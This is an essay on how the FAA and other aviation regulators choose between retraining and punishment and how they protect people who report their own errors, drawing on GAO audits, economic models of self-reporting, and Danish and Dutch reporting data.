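A pilot whose certificate is revoked can apply for a new one, although the FAA cannot reinstate the old one. Flying hours from before the revocation still count towards the experience requirement. The one-year wait before applying looks partly like a penalty, as does California's fixed wait for doctors, but the FAA can shorten the pilot's wait.

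A pilot can normally keep flying while appealing any of these orders. The FAA can prevent that by issuing an emergency order, which takes effect immediately. It generally does so when a pilot is unqualified, when it has reasonable grounds to question the pilot's qualifications, or when the pilot will not cooperate as the law requires. The pilot must also be in a position to use the certificate, which someone in prison, for example, is not.

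Pilots can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency best known for investigating crashes. A judge hears the case first, and either side can then appeal to the full board. After that, the pilot can go to a federal court. In an emergency case, the NTSB must decide within 60 days unless the pilot agrees to a slower timetable. The pilot can also dispute that there is an emergency and, if the NTSB agrees with the pilot, can fly during the appeal.

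Sixty days without work is hard on an airline pilot, but a UK interim order can keep a doctor from working for much longer. An FAA emergency order can still be more drastic, because it can revoke the pilot's certificate.

### Six months to punish

The FAA generally has six months from the date of a violation to start a punitive action against a certificate, and two years for most fines. If a pilot breaks a rule on March 1 and the FAA wants a 90-day suspension, it has to begin the case by about September 1.

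This deadline applies to punishment but not to action taken to protect safety. A pilot who was dangerously incompetent in March may still be dangerous in October, while the case for punishing a minor violation weakens over time.

The deadline can interfere with retraining. If the pilot in this example agrees to finish a course by September 15 and then doesn't, the FAA may no longer be able to suspend the certificate as a punishment. Inspectors therefore have to keep track of the deadline, and can ask the lawyers whether the pilot should sign an agreement extending it. A cooperative pilot may have to give up some legal protection to be retrained instead of punished.

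### One runway error, two versions

A controller tells a private pilot to taxi towards a runway and "hold short", meaning stop before the painted line that keeps waiting aircraft clear of the runway. The pilot repeats the instruction correctly over the radio, then crosses the line. No other plane is nearby.

The crossing is inadvertent if the pilot is looking for a taxiway sign and doesn't notice the line, but deliberate if the pilot sees the line, remembers the instruction, looks both ways and crosses to save a minute.

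| Question for the inspector | Inadvertent | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot knowingly break a rule? | No | Yes |
| Was the pilot reckless? | Probably not | Perhaps, but the first answer already requires a referral |
| Does cooperation matter? | Yes, it makes a compliance action possible | It cannot normally prevent a referral |
| What is the likely response? | Training in airport signs and markings | The lawyers consider a fixed-length suspension |
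| Does the FAA record a violation? | No | Yes, if it proves the case |

Even if the pilot crossed the line inadvertently, the case goes to the lawyers if the pilot skips the training. If the pilot turns out not to know what the line means, the inspector may ask for a re-examination, and the FAA can suspend the certificate indefinitely until the pilot passes. For a deliberate crossing, the lawyers could seek revocation if they thought it showed a lack of judgement or responsibility.

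An industry association told GAO about one such case, in which a pilot crossed a hold-short line by mistake, explained to an inspector how it had happened and asked for extra training. Under the old policy, the association said, the FAA would have suspended the pilot, who might never have received the training.

A deliberate crossing and a mistaken one look the same from the control tower, which makes it hard for the inspector to tell them apart. The radio recording proves that the pilot heard the instruction, but not that the pilot saw the line. Like the nurse who ignored a warning, a pilot who crossed deliberately has a reason to call it an honest mistake, and will seem willing if they apologise and volunteer for a course.

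### Fewer enforcement actions, longer suspensions

Enforcement actions closed by the FAA's Flight Standards office, which oversees pilots, airlines and mechanics, fell 82%, from 4,998 in 2012 to 881 in 2019. GAO's count includes both administrative actions (warning notices and letters of correction) and legal ones (fines, suspensions and revocations). Across the whole agency, administrative actions fell from more than 6,000 a year to under 2,000, while legal actions fell only slightly. So the Compliance Program seems mainly to have replaced warning letters with counselling and training, and to have done much less to reduce the number of people facing fines or the loss of a certificate.

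The median suspension rose over the same period from 60 days to 90. It could have risen without the FAA becoming harsher towards any given violation, if the agency began retraining pilots who would once have received short suspensions. Suppose it would once have suspended five pilots for 30, 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, a median of 60. If it now retrains the first two and treats the others as before, the median becomes 90. But legal enforcement fell only slightly, so this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. FAA officials said that their lawyers' recent cases had been more complex. Also, in 2018 most inspectors stopped proposing penalties and left the lawyers to decide the length of suspensions.

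GAO's main criticism was that the FAA did not know whether the new policy had made flying safer. Of the eight offices responsible for safety rules, three had begun to evaluate the policy, two planned to, and three had no plans to. Officials in one of the last three said nobody had told them to evaluate it, and officials in another said they already understood the benefits.

The FAA instead had opinions and encouraging examples. Officials in five of the seven field offices thought that compliance had improved, as did 8 of the 13 industry associations and organisations that GAO interviewed. But airlines and pilots have an obvious reason to like a policy under which they pay fewer penalties. In one example, an airline reported that its mechanics had repeatedly installed the wrong parts, and an FAA team traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue. The airline has since reported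 fewer such errors. FAA officials also pointed to a fall in fatal accidents, but accepted that the policy was not the only cause.

The FAA has since done what the auditors asked, at least formally. In 2021 it set up an Executive Council to oversee the programme, and a 2022 FAA order requires the council's chair to report to the head of the agency every year on trends in violations and weaknesses in the policy. In May 2025 the FAA showed that it had completed annual assessments over the previous four years, and GAO closed its recommendation.

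That is an improvement, but it doesn't settle whether retraining works better than punishment. The FAA reported the results of these assessments internally, and one goal it measured was whether people corrected the violations that inspectors found. A high score would show that the programme was working as designed, but the FAA could have got similar results by threatening everyone with suspension. A more informative study would take pilots who made similar errors just before and just after the 2015 change, and compare how many made another. Even that would be imperfect, because inspectors may have become more likely to hear about second errors once pilots had less to fear.

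### Should a near-disaster change the response?

In August 2015 an Allegiant Air plane began to lift off too early. The pilot almost lost control but stopped safely. Allegiant's maintenance contractor had failed to fit a cotter pin, a small fastener that keeps other parts from working loose, on a critical flight control. Inspectors proposed suspending the contractor for 30 days, but FAA regional officials reduced this to a compliance action, according to a Reuters report by David Shepardson.

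The FAA based its policy on the idea that the greatest danger comes from an operator who is unwilling or unable to follow the rules, regardless of what happened on a particular day. The Transportation Department's inspector general objected in a 2019 audit, *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety*, which recommended that inspectors consider the severity of the outcome when choosing between a compliance action and enforcement. The FAA rejected the recommendation, according to Aviation Week's *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*, and it was still open in December 2020.

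The FAA's position is the standard one in just culture, and the FAA was right to refuse if the inspector general meant that a contractor deserves a heavier penalty when bad luck makes the outcome worse. But outcome bias is an odd accusation to make in the Allegiant case, because nobody was hurt. The violation was alarming because of what it could have caused. According to Shepardson, the audit estimated that about 30,000 passengers were put at risk, and called for stricter oversight of violations that "could result in catastrophic outcomes". That argument is about risk, and it would have been just as strong if a mechanic had found the pin missing in the hangar.

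The FAA's manual already allows this kind of argument. Under the fourth ground for enforcement, officials consider how likely and how severe the danger was. They could have treated a missing part in a flight control as an unacceptable risk regardless of how the takeoff ended. Judging potential severity would keep most of what the inspector general wanted and still treat two equally careless contractors alike.

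The FAA should also check more carefully when a risk is severe, whether or not it punishes anyone. The inspector general's stronger complaint was that FAA inspectors had closed six of eight compliance actions before making sure that Allegiant had corrected anything. In another case that GAO describes, an airline's maintenance provider failed to complete required inspections for 20 months despite compliance actions, and the FAA did not take enforcement action. In 2025 the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA had left problems with maintenance practices at SkyWest Airlines unresolved for more than four years, and that its inspectors did not always recognise repeat violations.

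In these cases, inspectors failed to enforce the condition that anyone who doesn't fix a problem loses the right to lenient treatment. The failures aren't evidence that the FAA should punish honest mistakes. The risk of this happening is probably greater with airlines than with individual pilots, because an inspector can easily check that a pilot has taken a course but may need months to find out whether an airline has changed how it maintains its planes.

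### The harder line on drones

The FAA no longer chooses between correction and enforcement for most drone violations. On January 21, 2026, it issued a bulletin, as part of Order 2150.3C, that requires legal enforcement when someone flies a drone in a way that endangers the public, breaks airspace restrictions or helps to commit another crime. Before that, the agency could use compliance actions for drone operators who had been careless but were willing and able to comply (Federal Register, 2026). The change followed an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2025.

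The categories are broad. According to Zoldi's *Hammer and Nails*, violations of airspace restrictions include flying in controlled airspace without permission and flying without Remote ID, a system that broadcasts a drone's identity and location. An inspector who thinks training would be enough can get an exception only if both the office's director and the FAA's Chief Counsel approve.

A hobbyist might misread a map and fly a small drone over a park just inside controlled airspace. A year earlier, an inspector could have explained the map and closed the case. Now the case goes to the lawyers by default, as it would if the hobbyist had known about the restriction and ignored it. Kerry Fleming, a former FAA airspace manager whom Zoldi quotes, complained that operators face severe penalties for violations "whether purposely or accidentally".

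Under the bulletin, if a certified drone pilot's flying shows a lack of care, judgement or responsibility, the FAA will also generally revoke the certificate as a protective remedy and impose a fine as punishment. It will usually revoke the person's other pilot certificates too, so an airline captain could lose the certificate they need for work because of how they flew a drone. The bulletin widened a 2021 policy under which the FAA already combined revocation and fines for some drone pilots, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026). The association, which represents pilots who spray crops, welcomed the firmer language.

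In April 2026 the FAA added a fast settlement scheme for first-time violators, which it will use at selected places and times. Operators who accept the offer pay a much smaller fine or serve a much shorter suspension. They must return the signed form and comply within 10 days, and they give up any right to appeal. The settlement counts as a finding of violation, whereas in a compliance action a pilot who takes responsibility ends up with no violation on record.

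There are reasons to treat drones differently. Many operators have little or no aviation training, and the FAA can't suspend a certificate that an operator never had. The FAA may also have less to lose if drone operators stop talking to it, because a hobbyist's account of a flight over a stadium is probably less useful than an airline's report that its parts catalogue is confusing mechanics. But the Federal Register notice describes the aim as deterring "clueless, careless, and criminal violations", and penalties do little to deter people who don't know the rules. At best, news of large fines might prompt them to look up the rules before flying.

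Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. According to published FAA figures cited by Zoldi, the agency issued fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025, and acted against eight drone pilots' certificates in 2025. The bulletin did not add inspectors. Jennifer Ambrose, a former FAA lawyer, told Zoldi that the effect would largely depend on whether the agency had the resources to follow up.

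The bulletin leaves the rules for crewed aircraft unchanged, but those may not be secure either. After a private jet and a Southwest Airlines plane nearly collided in Chicago in February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that pilots who fail to follow controllers' orders should lose their licences. Taken literally, that would include the pilot who missed the hold-short line by mistake. Kent Jackson, an aviation lawyer writing in Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, hoped that the government would not follow through. He pointed out that the order setting out the Compliance Program is guidance and lacks the force of law, so the FAA could change it without the full process for making a regulation. A pilot who speaks openly to an inspector therefore relies partly on a policy that the agency can withdraw.

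## How can people report their own errors without losing their licence?

Before admitting an error, a pilot has to guess what a report will cost, what silence might cost, and how likely anyone is to find out. A simple inequality connects these guesses. Let L be the cost of reporting, p the probability that the authorities discover a concealed error, and C the cost to the pilot if they do. A pilot who cares only about his or her own interests reports when

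L < p × C

L and C include anything the pilot would mind losing, such as income, reputation or flying days, and can be measured in any unit as long as both use the same one. If L is 10 and C is 40, the pilot reports only if p, the chance of discovery, is above 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A pilot who puts that chance at 0.1 therefore won't report. A regulator can change this decision in three ways.

| | L | p | C | p × C | Does the pilot report? |
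|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | No |
| Make reporting cheaper | 3 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Punish concealment more heavily | 10 | 0.1 | 120 | 12 | Yes |
| Detect more errors | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Yes |

The last two methods work badly for errors that only the pilot knows about. If p is 0.01 and L stays at 10, C has to exceed 1,000, and a regulator that has already revoked someone's certificate has little left to threaten them with. Heavy penalties for silence can also punish people who never noticed their mistake, because an investigator may be unable to tell them from people who hid one. Reducing L, what the pilot loses by reporting, is more promising, but with C at 40 and p at 0.01, L has to fall below 0.4.

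### Kaplow and Shavell's model

Economists have studied the same choice among people who break the law on purpose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model people deciding whether to do something that benefits them and harms others. Anyone who does it and reports it pays a penalty r. The authority examines everyone else with probability p, and those it catches pay a larger penalty s. People report if r is no more than p × s, the same inequality as above in different letters. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people report when the two sides are equal.

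They concluded that the authority should set the penalty for confessing equal to the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty for getting caught. Suppose 1,000 firms could save money by dumping waste, the authority inspects a quarter of them, and the penalty for getting caught is 40. A firm that dumps expects to pay 10. If the authority now offers a penalty of exactly 10 to any firm that confesses, firms still dump only if they would gain more than 10, so deterrence is unchanged. But if 200 firms dump and confess, the authority has to inspect only a quarter of the other 800, so it saves money by making 200 inspections instead of 250.

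In the model, if firms that confessed faced no penalty, any firm that stood to gain from dumping could dump and then confess, which is a good reason to deny immunity for deliberate violations. Forgiving an unintentional error weakens deterrence less, though it may still weaken it somewhat. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis extends to accidents that people can make less likely by taking precautions, and a promise of forgiveness could make people less careful. This is probably a minor worry with a pilot who would die in the crash, and a bigger one with a company deciding how much to spend on maintenance.

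Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people stay silent in practice. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught or the penalty, or not realise that they did anything wrong. And some know that they are less likely than most to be caught. A reduction based on the average chance of discovery will not persuade a pilot who knows that nobody else saw the error.

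In the model, reports are useful mainly because they save the authority the cost of catching people, although there is a footnote about how early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. Aviation regulators want reports mainly for the information they contain about hazards. If a pilot's report of a confusing runway sign could prevent a collision, it may justify a larger reduction in the penalty than the model supports.

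### Conscience, shame and trust

The inequality also leaves out feelings such as guilt, which makes silence harder, and shame, which makes reporting harder. With p at 0.05 and C at 40, silence has an expected loss of only 2, but a pilot who would lie awake worrying about the next crew might accept a loss of 10 to warn them.

Trust matters because pilots act on the consequences they expect, whatever the rules promise. Suppose a scheme promises no penalty for an honest report, but a pilot sees a 10% chance that someone will break the promise, causing the pilot a loss of 40. The expected loss from reporting is then 4, so the pilot reports only if p is above 0.1. *Reporting culture*, by the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, describes how trust changes what people report. People first report other people's failings, then their own organisation's, and admit personal mistakes only when the atmosphere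 is open and confidential. Trust also affects how much they say, since a pilot can file a report and leave out the embarrassing part.

Fair treatment may matter separately from fear of legal consequences. *Procedural justice for all?*, Woodlock's 2022 survey of aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, found that their support for the rules was more closely associated with how fair they thought the process was than with their anxiety about legal consequences. That anxiety had the most influence in Portugal. The survey cannot show that fairness caused this support, because engineers who already respected the authorities may have judged their procedures more kindly.

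### Four ways to protect a reporter

Aviation schemes differ in how they limit the consequences of reporting an error. The table is based on the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) and the European Union's Regulation 376/2014.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | What the reporter avoids | What the protection leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
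| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | A fine or suspension, though the FAA can still find a violation | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence, people with a violation in the past five years, and reports filed after 10 days |
| Airline safety action programmes | The airline and a review committee | FAA action, and company discipline based on the report | Intentional or reckless conduct, crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification and events outside work |
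| Voluntary disclosure by companies | The FAA | Enforcement against the company | Violations that the company does not promptly correct |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | The employer, a national authority or the EU's aviation agency | Proceedings over inadvertent breaches known only from the report, and penalties from the employer | Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk |

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude by mistake on Monday and reports it to NASA on Thursday. NASA stamps the date on the strip of the form that has the pilot's name, sends the strip back without keeping a copy, and removes anything else in the report that could identify the pilot. If nobody else noticed the error, the FAA will not learn who made it.

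If a controller did notice, the FAA can investigate using radar and radio recordings but not the report. If it finds that the pilot violated a rule, the pilot shows the strip as proof of having filed in time, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension. The finding stays on record, however, and the pilot cannot use the waiver again for five years.

This arrangement changes the inequality, because a report to NASA does not raise p, the probability of discovery. Suppose a finding of violation harms the pilot by 10 units and a suspension adds another 30. Staying silent has an expected harm of 40p, while reporting has an expected harm of 10p plus a few minutes of paperwork. Reporting is better even when p is quite small, which may help explain why NASA receives so many reports.

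The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, which is dangerous for anyone who doesn't know this. NASA warns people not to report them through the system, because it forwards those reports to the authorities with the name attached. The condition that a violation be "inadvertent and not deliberate" is also hard to apply, as the helicopter magazine Rotor & Wing International points out. A pilot who misreads an altimeter clearly meets it, but one who deliberately skips a checklist item, believing it to be harmless, may not.

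The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because it appears in an advisory circular that has no force of law, while the ban is a federal regulation. The regulation forbids the FAA to use NASA reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. Neither the waiver nor the ban covers what a pilot tells an FAA inspector in the hope of a compliance action, even if the pilot has also reported the error to NASA.

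**Airline safety action programmes.** Unlike NASA, an airline can retrain people. In these programmes, a committee reviews reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff. It has one representative each from the airline, the employees (usually their union) and the FAA. The members try to agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. Each member must find the decision acceptable, even if not ideal. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

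Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, even if it already knew about the error. But the committee can require training, counselling or a new test of competence. If the employee does not complete the requirement, the committee excludes the report and refers the event to the FAA.

Employees cannot be certain that the committee will accept their report, so they have to weigh the risk of exclusion when deciding whether to submit one. The FAA limits how it uses most excluded reports. If a report is excluded for recklessness, for example, the FAA may use basic facts such as the flight number, the time and the apparent violation to begin an independent investigation, but it may not use the rest of the report or the committee's interviews. If the report seems to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA can use all of it.

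The programmes also make it harder for one crew member to keep quiet. If a captain reports an error, the first officer's chance of being found out rises from almost zero to near certainty. The committee can invite the first officer to report on the same terms, and it refers the possible violation to the FAA if he or she doesn't.

The FAA has gradually reduced the consequences for people who file these reports. In October 2015 it stopped issuing even warning letters for reports that a committee had accepted. In a 2018 notice, the FAA predicted that reporting would rise further as a result, but it gave no measurement of the effect.

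**Voluntary disclosure by companies.** If an airline discovers that it missed a required inspection on 20 planes, it can avoid FAA enforcement by telling the agency and promptly fixing both the planes and the cause of the lapse. This gives the airline a stronger reason to look for its own violations, because it no longer has to choose between hiding them and being fined.

Companies and their employees can have different interests in a disclosure. The economists Angelucci and Han note that schemes for companies to disclose corporate crime reduce the company's penalty and often protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees to report their own misconduct are rare. In aviation, if the FAA decides that an employee was solely responsible for a violation, it may accept retraining that employee as the company's whole remedy. Retraining one mechanic is usually cheaper than rewriting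 a maintenance procedure, so an airline has some reason to blame the mechanic.

An employee who was under pressure to break the rules can go directly to the FAA. The FAA's enforcement manual allows it to reduce or drop the case against someone who admits taking part in a violation while reporting another person's. Only the FAA's Chief Counsel can agree to this, and the agency generally does not suggest it unless the informant would otherwise stay silent.

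EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report many kinds of event within 72 hours. Subject to national criminal law, national authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they know about only from a report. If they open a disciplinary or administrative case on other evidence, they may not use the report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report reveals.

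This protection does not apply to wilful misconduct. It also does not apply when someone showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and either caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. This second exception is close to recklessness but may be broader, because a person can be too distracted to notice a risk that is obvious to others. Because the exception mentions damage, the outcome may also influence who keeps their protection, although seriously compromising safety is enough even if no damage results.

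The EU also discourages people from staying silent about events they must report. Under the regulation's preamble, someone who deliberately fails to report such an event should lose protection and face penalties if a colleague's report mentions them.

Some risks remain whatever a person reports. An airline may discover the error from its flight recordings, which the regulation does not cover, according to *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). Injured passengers can still sue, and prosecutors can act under national criminal law. Woodlock describes how a Greek court convicted an engineer of manslaughter after a Helios Airways plane crashed in 2005. He won his appeal after an eight-year legal battle. That case predates the regulation and did not depend on a self-report, but an engineer deciding whether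 to admit a mistake might well think of it.

Five years after the rules took effect, the European Commission found that authorities were receiving more reports, and more complete ones, but that countries had trouble applying the just culture provisions. Some had not properly appointed the body meant to enforce them, according to Woodlock. The increase in reports is weak evidence that the protections work, because the same regulation made many reports compulsory.

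### Confidentiality, anonymity, waivers and evidence bans

People often describe all these schemes as "immunity", but they rely on four different protections.

- **Confidentiality** means that the recipient knows who reported and does not tell others.
- **Anonymity** means that nobody who holds the report can tell who wrote it.
- **A waiver of penalty** means that the authority may know exactly who broke the rule, and may even record a violation, but does not punish it.
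- **A ban on using the report as evidence** means that the authority cannot rely on the report, but can still punish the person if it proves the case in another way.

NASA's system uses all four. A report is confidential while NASA has the identity strip and becomes anonymous once NASA has returned the strip and removed other identifying details. The waiver and the ban on evidence matter only if the FAA discovers the error by itself. In criminal law, "use immunity" is an evidence ban without a waiver. If the US Attorney General approves it for a mechanic who admits falsifying records, prosecutors cannot use his testimony against him, but they can still charge him if they have other evidence.

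A regulator that wants to protect passengers also has to know whether a report can lead to retraining or a restriction.

| Protection | Can the report lead to retraining or a protective restriction? |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only if the recipient has the power to arrange it. An airline's review committee does, and NASA does not |
| Anonymity | No, because nobody knows whom to retrain. The authority can still fix a confusing sign or procedure |
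| Waiver of penalty | Yes, unless the waiver covers protective measures too. NASA's waiver excludes cases that reveal a lack of competence |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | It depends on whether the ban covers protective measures as well as punishment |

The EU's rules only partly address this last problem. They allow national authorities to take "any action necessary for maintaining or improving aviation safety", so a regulator can presumably order a competence test after a report. They are less clear about employers, who must not subject a reporter to "any prejudice" because of a report. The regulation does not define prejudice, so an airline and a pilot could disagree about whether taking the pilot off the schedule for a week of simulator training after a report is a safety measure or a punishment for reporting.

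### Does immunity protect dangerous people?

On January 16, 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak on a plane as two pilots ran its engine at the gate. The pilots submitted the accident to their airline's safety action programme within 24 hours, and its review committee accepted it a week later. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. The FAA sent the pilots warning letters, and its investigators recommended a $55,000 fine for the airline.

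Another FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless and that nobody should close a fatal case so lightly. The complaint led to an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). It found that some committees treated the programme as an amnesty, and that the FAA had never properly defined the "intentional disregard for safety" that was supposed to disqualify a report. The audit did not decide whether the pilots had been reckless.

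The audit's best argument was that the FAA gets little in return for granting immunity after an accident. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate every accident anyway, so the El Paso pilots' report was unlikely to reveal much that investigators would otherwise miss. Immunity is more useful when a report is the only source. If a pilot would otherwise have said nothing, the FAA learns about a hazard and gives up only a penalty that it could never have imposed. Some people would have come forward without immunity, so the FAA does give up some penalties it could have imposed, but the exchange is still far better than in El Paso.

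The FAA's 2020 circular excludes intentional and reckless conduct from immunity and defines both, which its earlier guidance had not done clearly. A committee can also refuse a report if the person repeats a violation after the committee has addressed its cause. The circular still does not exclude accidents, although NASA's system does.

Time limits deal with people who confess only once they expect to get caught. Kaplow and Shavell argued that someone who confesses before the police have much evidence should get a large reduction, and someone who waits until the case is strong should get a small one. NASA's 10-day limit works in a similar way, since a pilot normally has to file before knowing whether the FAA will open a case. (The clock starts when the pilot knew or should have known about the violation, so a pilot who reasonably had no idea can still file later.)

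A strict deadline makes less sense when nobody else knows about the error. A mechanic who realises three weeks later that he may have left a bolt loose should still tell someone, and a missed deadline gives him a reason not to. Airline programmes used to apply strict time limits, but the FAA no longer lets committees consider lateness when a report is the only source of information about the error.

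None of these rules prevents anonymity from hiding repeated errors by one person. Suppose a pilot whose skills are failing strays from the assigned altitude once a month and reports every error to NASA. Because NASA removes the pilot's name, nobody can see after a year that the 12 reports came from the same person. The manager of an airline's programme could notice, because they have to record repeated violations by the same employee, and the committee could then arrange training or a test.

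That ability to intervene makes the programmes safer but less attractive to pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the inspector general's auditors that many pilots saw any corrective action, including extra simulator training, as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had left their programmes in disputes over the treatment of people who reported, and Delta's pilots had stayed out for two years. In the inequality, retraining counts towards L even though it is not a sanction. If the time and embarrassment of retraining amount to 3 and C is 40, the pilot needs to believe p is above 0.075.

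The FAA tries to limit the harm to employees' careers by advising airlines to keep corrective action from these programmes out of personnel files and official training records. A pilot can then accept a week in the simulator without worrying that it will damage his career. But another airline that later considers hiring him may not learn about the training, just as a hospital may not learn that a surgeon's last employer suspended him for 29 days.

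## Does the threat of punishment reduce error reports, and does just culture restore them?

If professionals weigh the consequences of reporting an error against the chance of discovery, they should report less when they fear punishment and more when the law protects them. The closest thing to a test comes from air traffic control in Denmark and the Netherlands. In 2001 Denmark began to protect controllers who reported their own errors, while three Dutch controllers were facing prosecution over a near-collision. Neither country had a control group, but the changes were abrupt enough that it is worth comparing the number of reports before and after.

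### Denmark protects its controllers

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on prime-time television that fear of sanctions kept his members from reporting losses of separation, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). A loss of separation occurs when two planes come closer together than the rules allow.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. Controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports must report specified hazardous events or face a fine. Someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

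Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of airlines, unions and regulators that studied just culture. The like-for-like increase was smaller, with reports of lost separation roughly tripling from 15 to between 40 and 50. The other 900 or so reports concerned events that controllers had apparently almost never reported before, which could include radio failures and planes departing from their clearances.

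Reports from pilots, who already had a habit of filing them, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. The Danish regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and reporting stayed near that level, averaging about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

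The reform probably caused most of the increase in reports, since Danish controllers are very unlikely to have started making three times as many errors within a year. It is much harder to tell which part of the reform was responsible, because the law made failing to report punishable, made reports confidential and gave honest reporters immunity, all on the same day. Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, set up a new department to investigate their reports, and told them what it had learned. Even controllers who had never feared punishment for reporting might have reported more because the law now required it.

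Confidentiality alone may explain much of the change in error reporting. Christensen (2007), who worked for the Danish regulator, recounted in *Learning from Incidents* that a freedom of information request in 1997 forced the regulator to reveal what was in its reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. The penalties for error had not become heavier, although some pilots may have worried that publicity would make a penalty more likely.

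The Danish law also allows protective restrictions. If a report suggests that a controller is no longer competent, Naviair's investigators can give managers the controller's name. Managers can then order retraining, limit the positions the controller works, or withdraw certification, but never as punishment, according to SKYbrary. Reports rose even though managers had these powers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants both honest reports and safe controllers. The evidence would be stronger if Naviair had published how often a report led to a restriction.

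### The Netherlands prosecutes its controllers

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines plane was taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors charged a controller, the controller's trainee, and their assistant. A court fined two of them and acquitted the third. In November 2002, appeal judges found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. LVNL, which employed all three, reacted angrily and thought prosecutors should have charged the organisation instead, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024).

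Moxon reported in Flight International that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said the prosecution had halved incident reports from controllers. The head of LVNL told him, "We are still suffering because of it." The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic providers, gives LVNL's own counts, which cover only incidents that air traffic control caused.

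| Year | Reported incidents caused by air traffic control | What happened in the courts and parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | |
| 2001 | 36 | |
| 2002 | 26 | The appeal ends in November with three convictions |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |
| 2006 | Not given | A law begins to protect people who report |

Reports fell 42% from 2000 to 2002, which is close to Eurocontrol's figure. They stayed low for two years and returned to their original level by 2004.

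The timing doesn't support the usual explanation, given by LVNL and others, that the convictions caused the fall in reports. Reports had already dropped in 2001, and the appeal did not end until more than ten months into 2002. If the case did frighten controllers, the investigation and the first trial must have caused most of the fall. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* likewise describes reports falling over the years of the proceedings. If so, a lenient verdict would come too late to prevent the fall in reports.

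Reports recovered about two years before the law that protects reporters, which is awkward for advocates of just culture. By then LVNL had been lobbying prosecutors, ministers and members of parliament, and controllers may have felt supported. They may also have become less afraid as the case receded. Either way, the Dutch figures are evidence that reports can fall during a prosecution, but not that legal protection brought them back.

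The numbers are also small. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 45 against 26 between two given years about 3% of the time, and more often between the highest and lowest of five years. But people at LVNL noticed other changes, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents, according to CANSO, and cooperated less with investigations.

For *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009), a former aviation police officer who later worked for LVNL, asked two Dutch airlines whether their pilots had reported less after judicial investigations of accidents. One of those investigations had ended with pilots being sentenced. Both airlines said they had seen no negative effect. Reports at one airline did dip in 2003, but the airline could not connect the dip with the investigation, and reports later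 rose after a campaign to encourage them.

Houtman suggested that controllers talk to one another more during a shift, so fear may spread faster among them. Another possible explanation is that airlines record flight data, which leaves pilots less to gain from staying silent. Prosecution may also have a smaller or less reliable effect than the Schiphol case suggests. LVNL (2024) calls its experience "one of the only reported cases" among air traffic providers. The prosecutions of RaDonda Vaught and Hadiza Bawa-Garba alarmed many clinicians, but that alarm doesn't show whether error reports fell afterward.

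### More errors or more candour?

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report, so it can rise because people make more errors or because they report more of them. GAIN Working Group E's advice to treat any increase as a healthy sign is therefore too optimistic, since a badly run control tower could also produce more reports by making more errors.

To know whether people are reporting more of their errors or making more of them, researchers need a second way of finding the same errors. Suppose software detects every loss of separation from radar recordings, whether or not a controller reports it, and controllers report 10 of these events in the first year and 30 in the second.

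| | Losses of separation on radar | Reported by controllers | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Second year, if controllers are more candid | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Second year, if controllers make more errors | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Second year, if they are safer and more candid | 40 | 30 | 75% |

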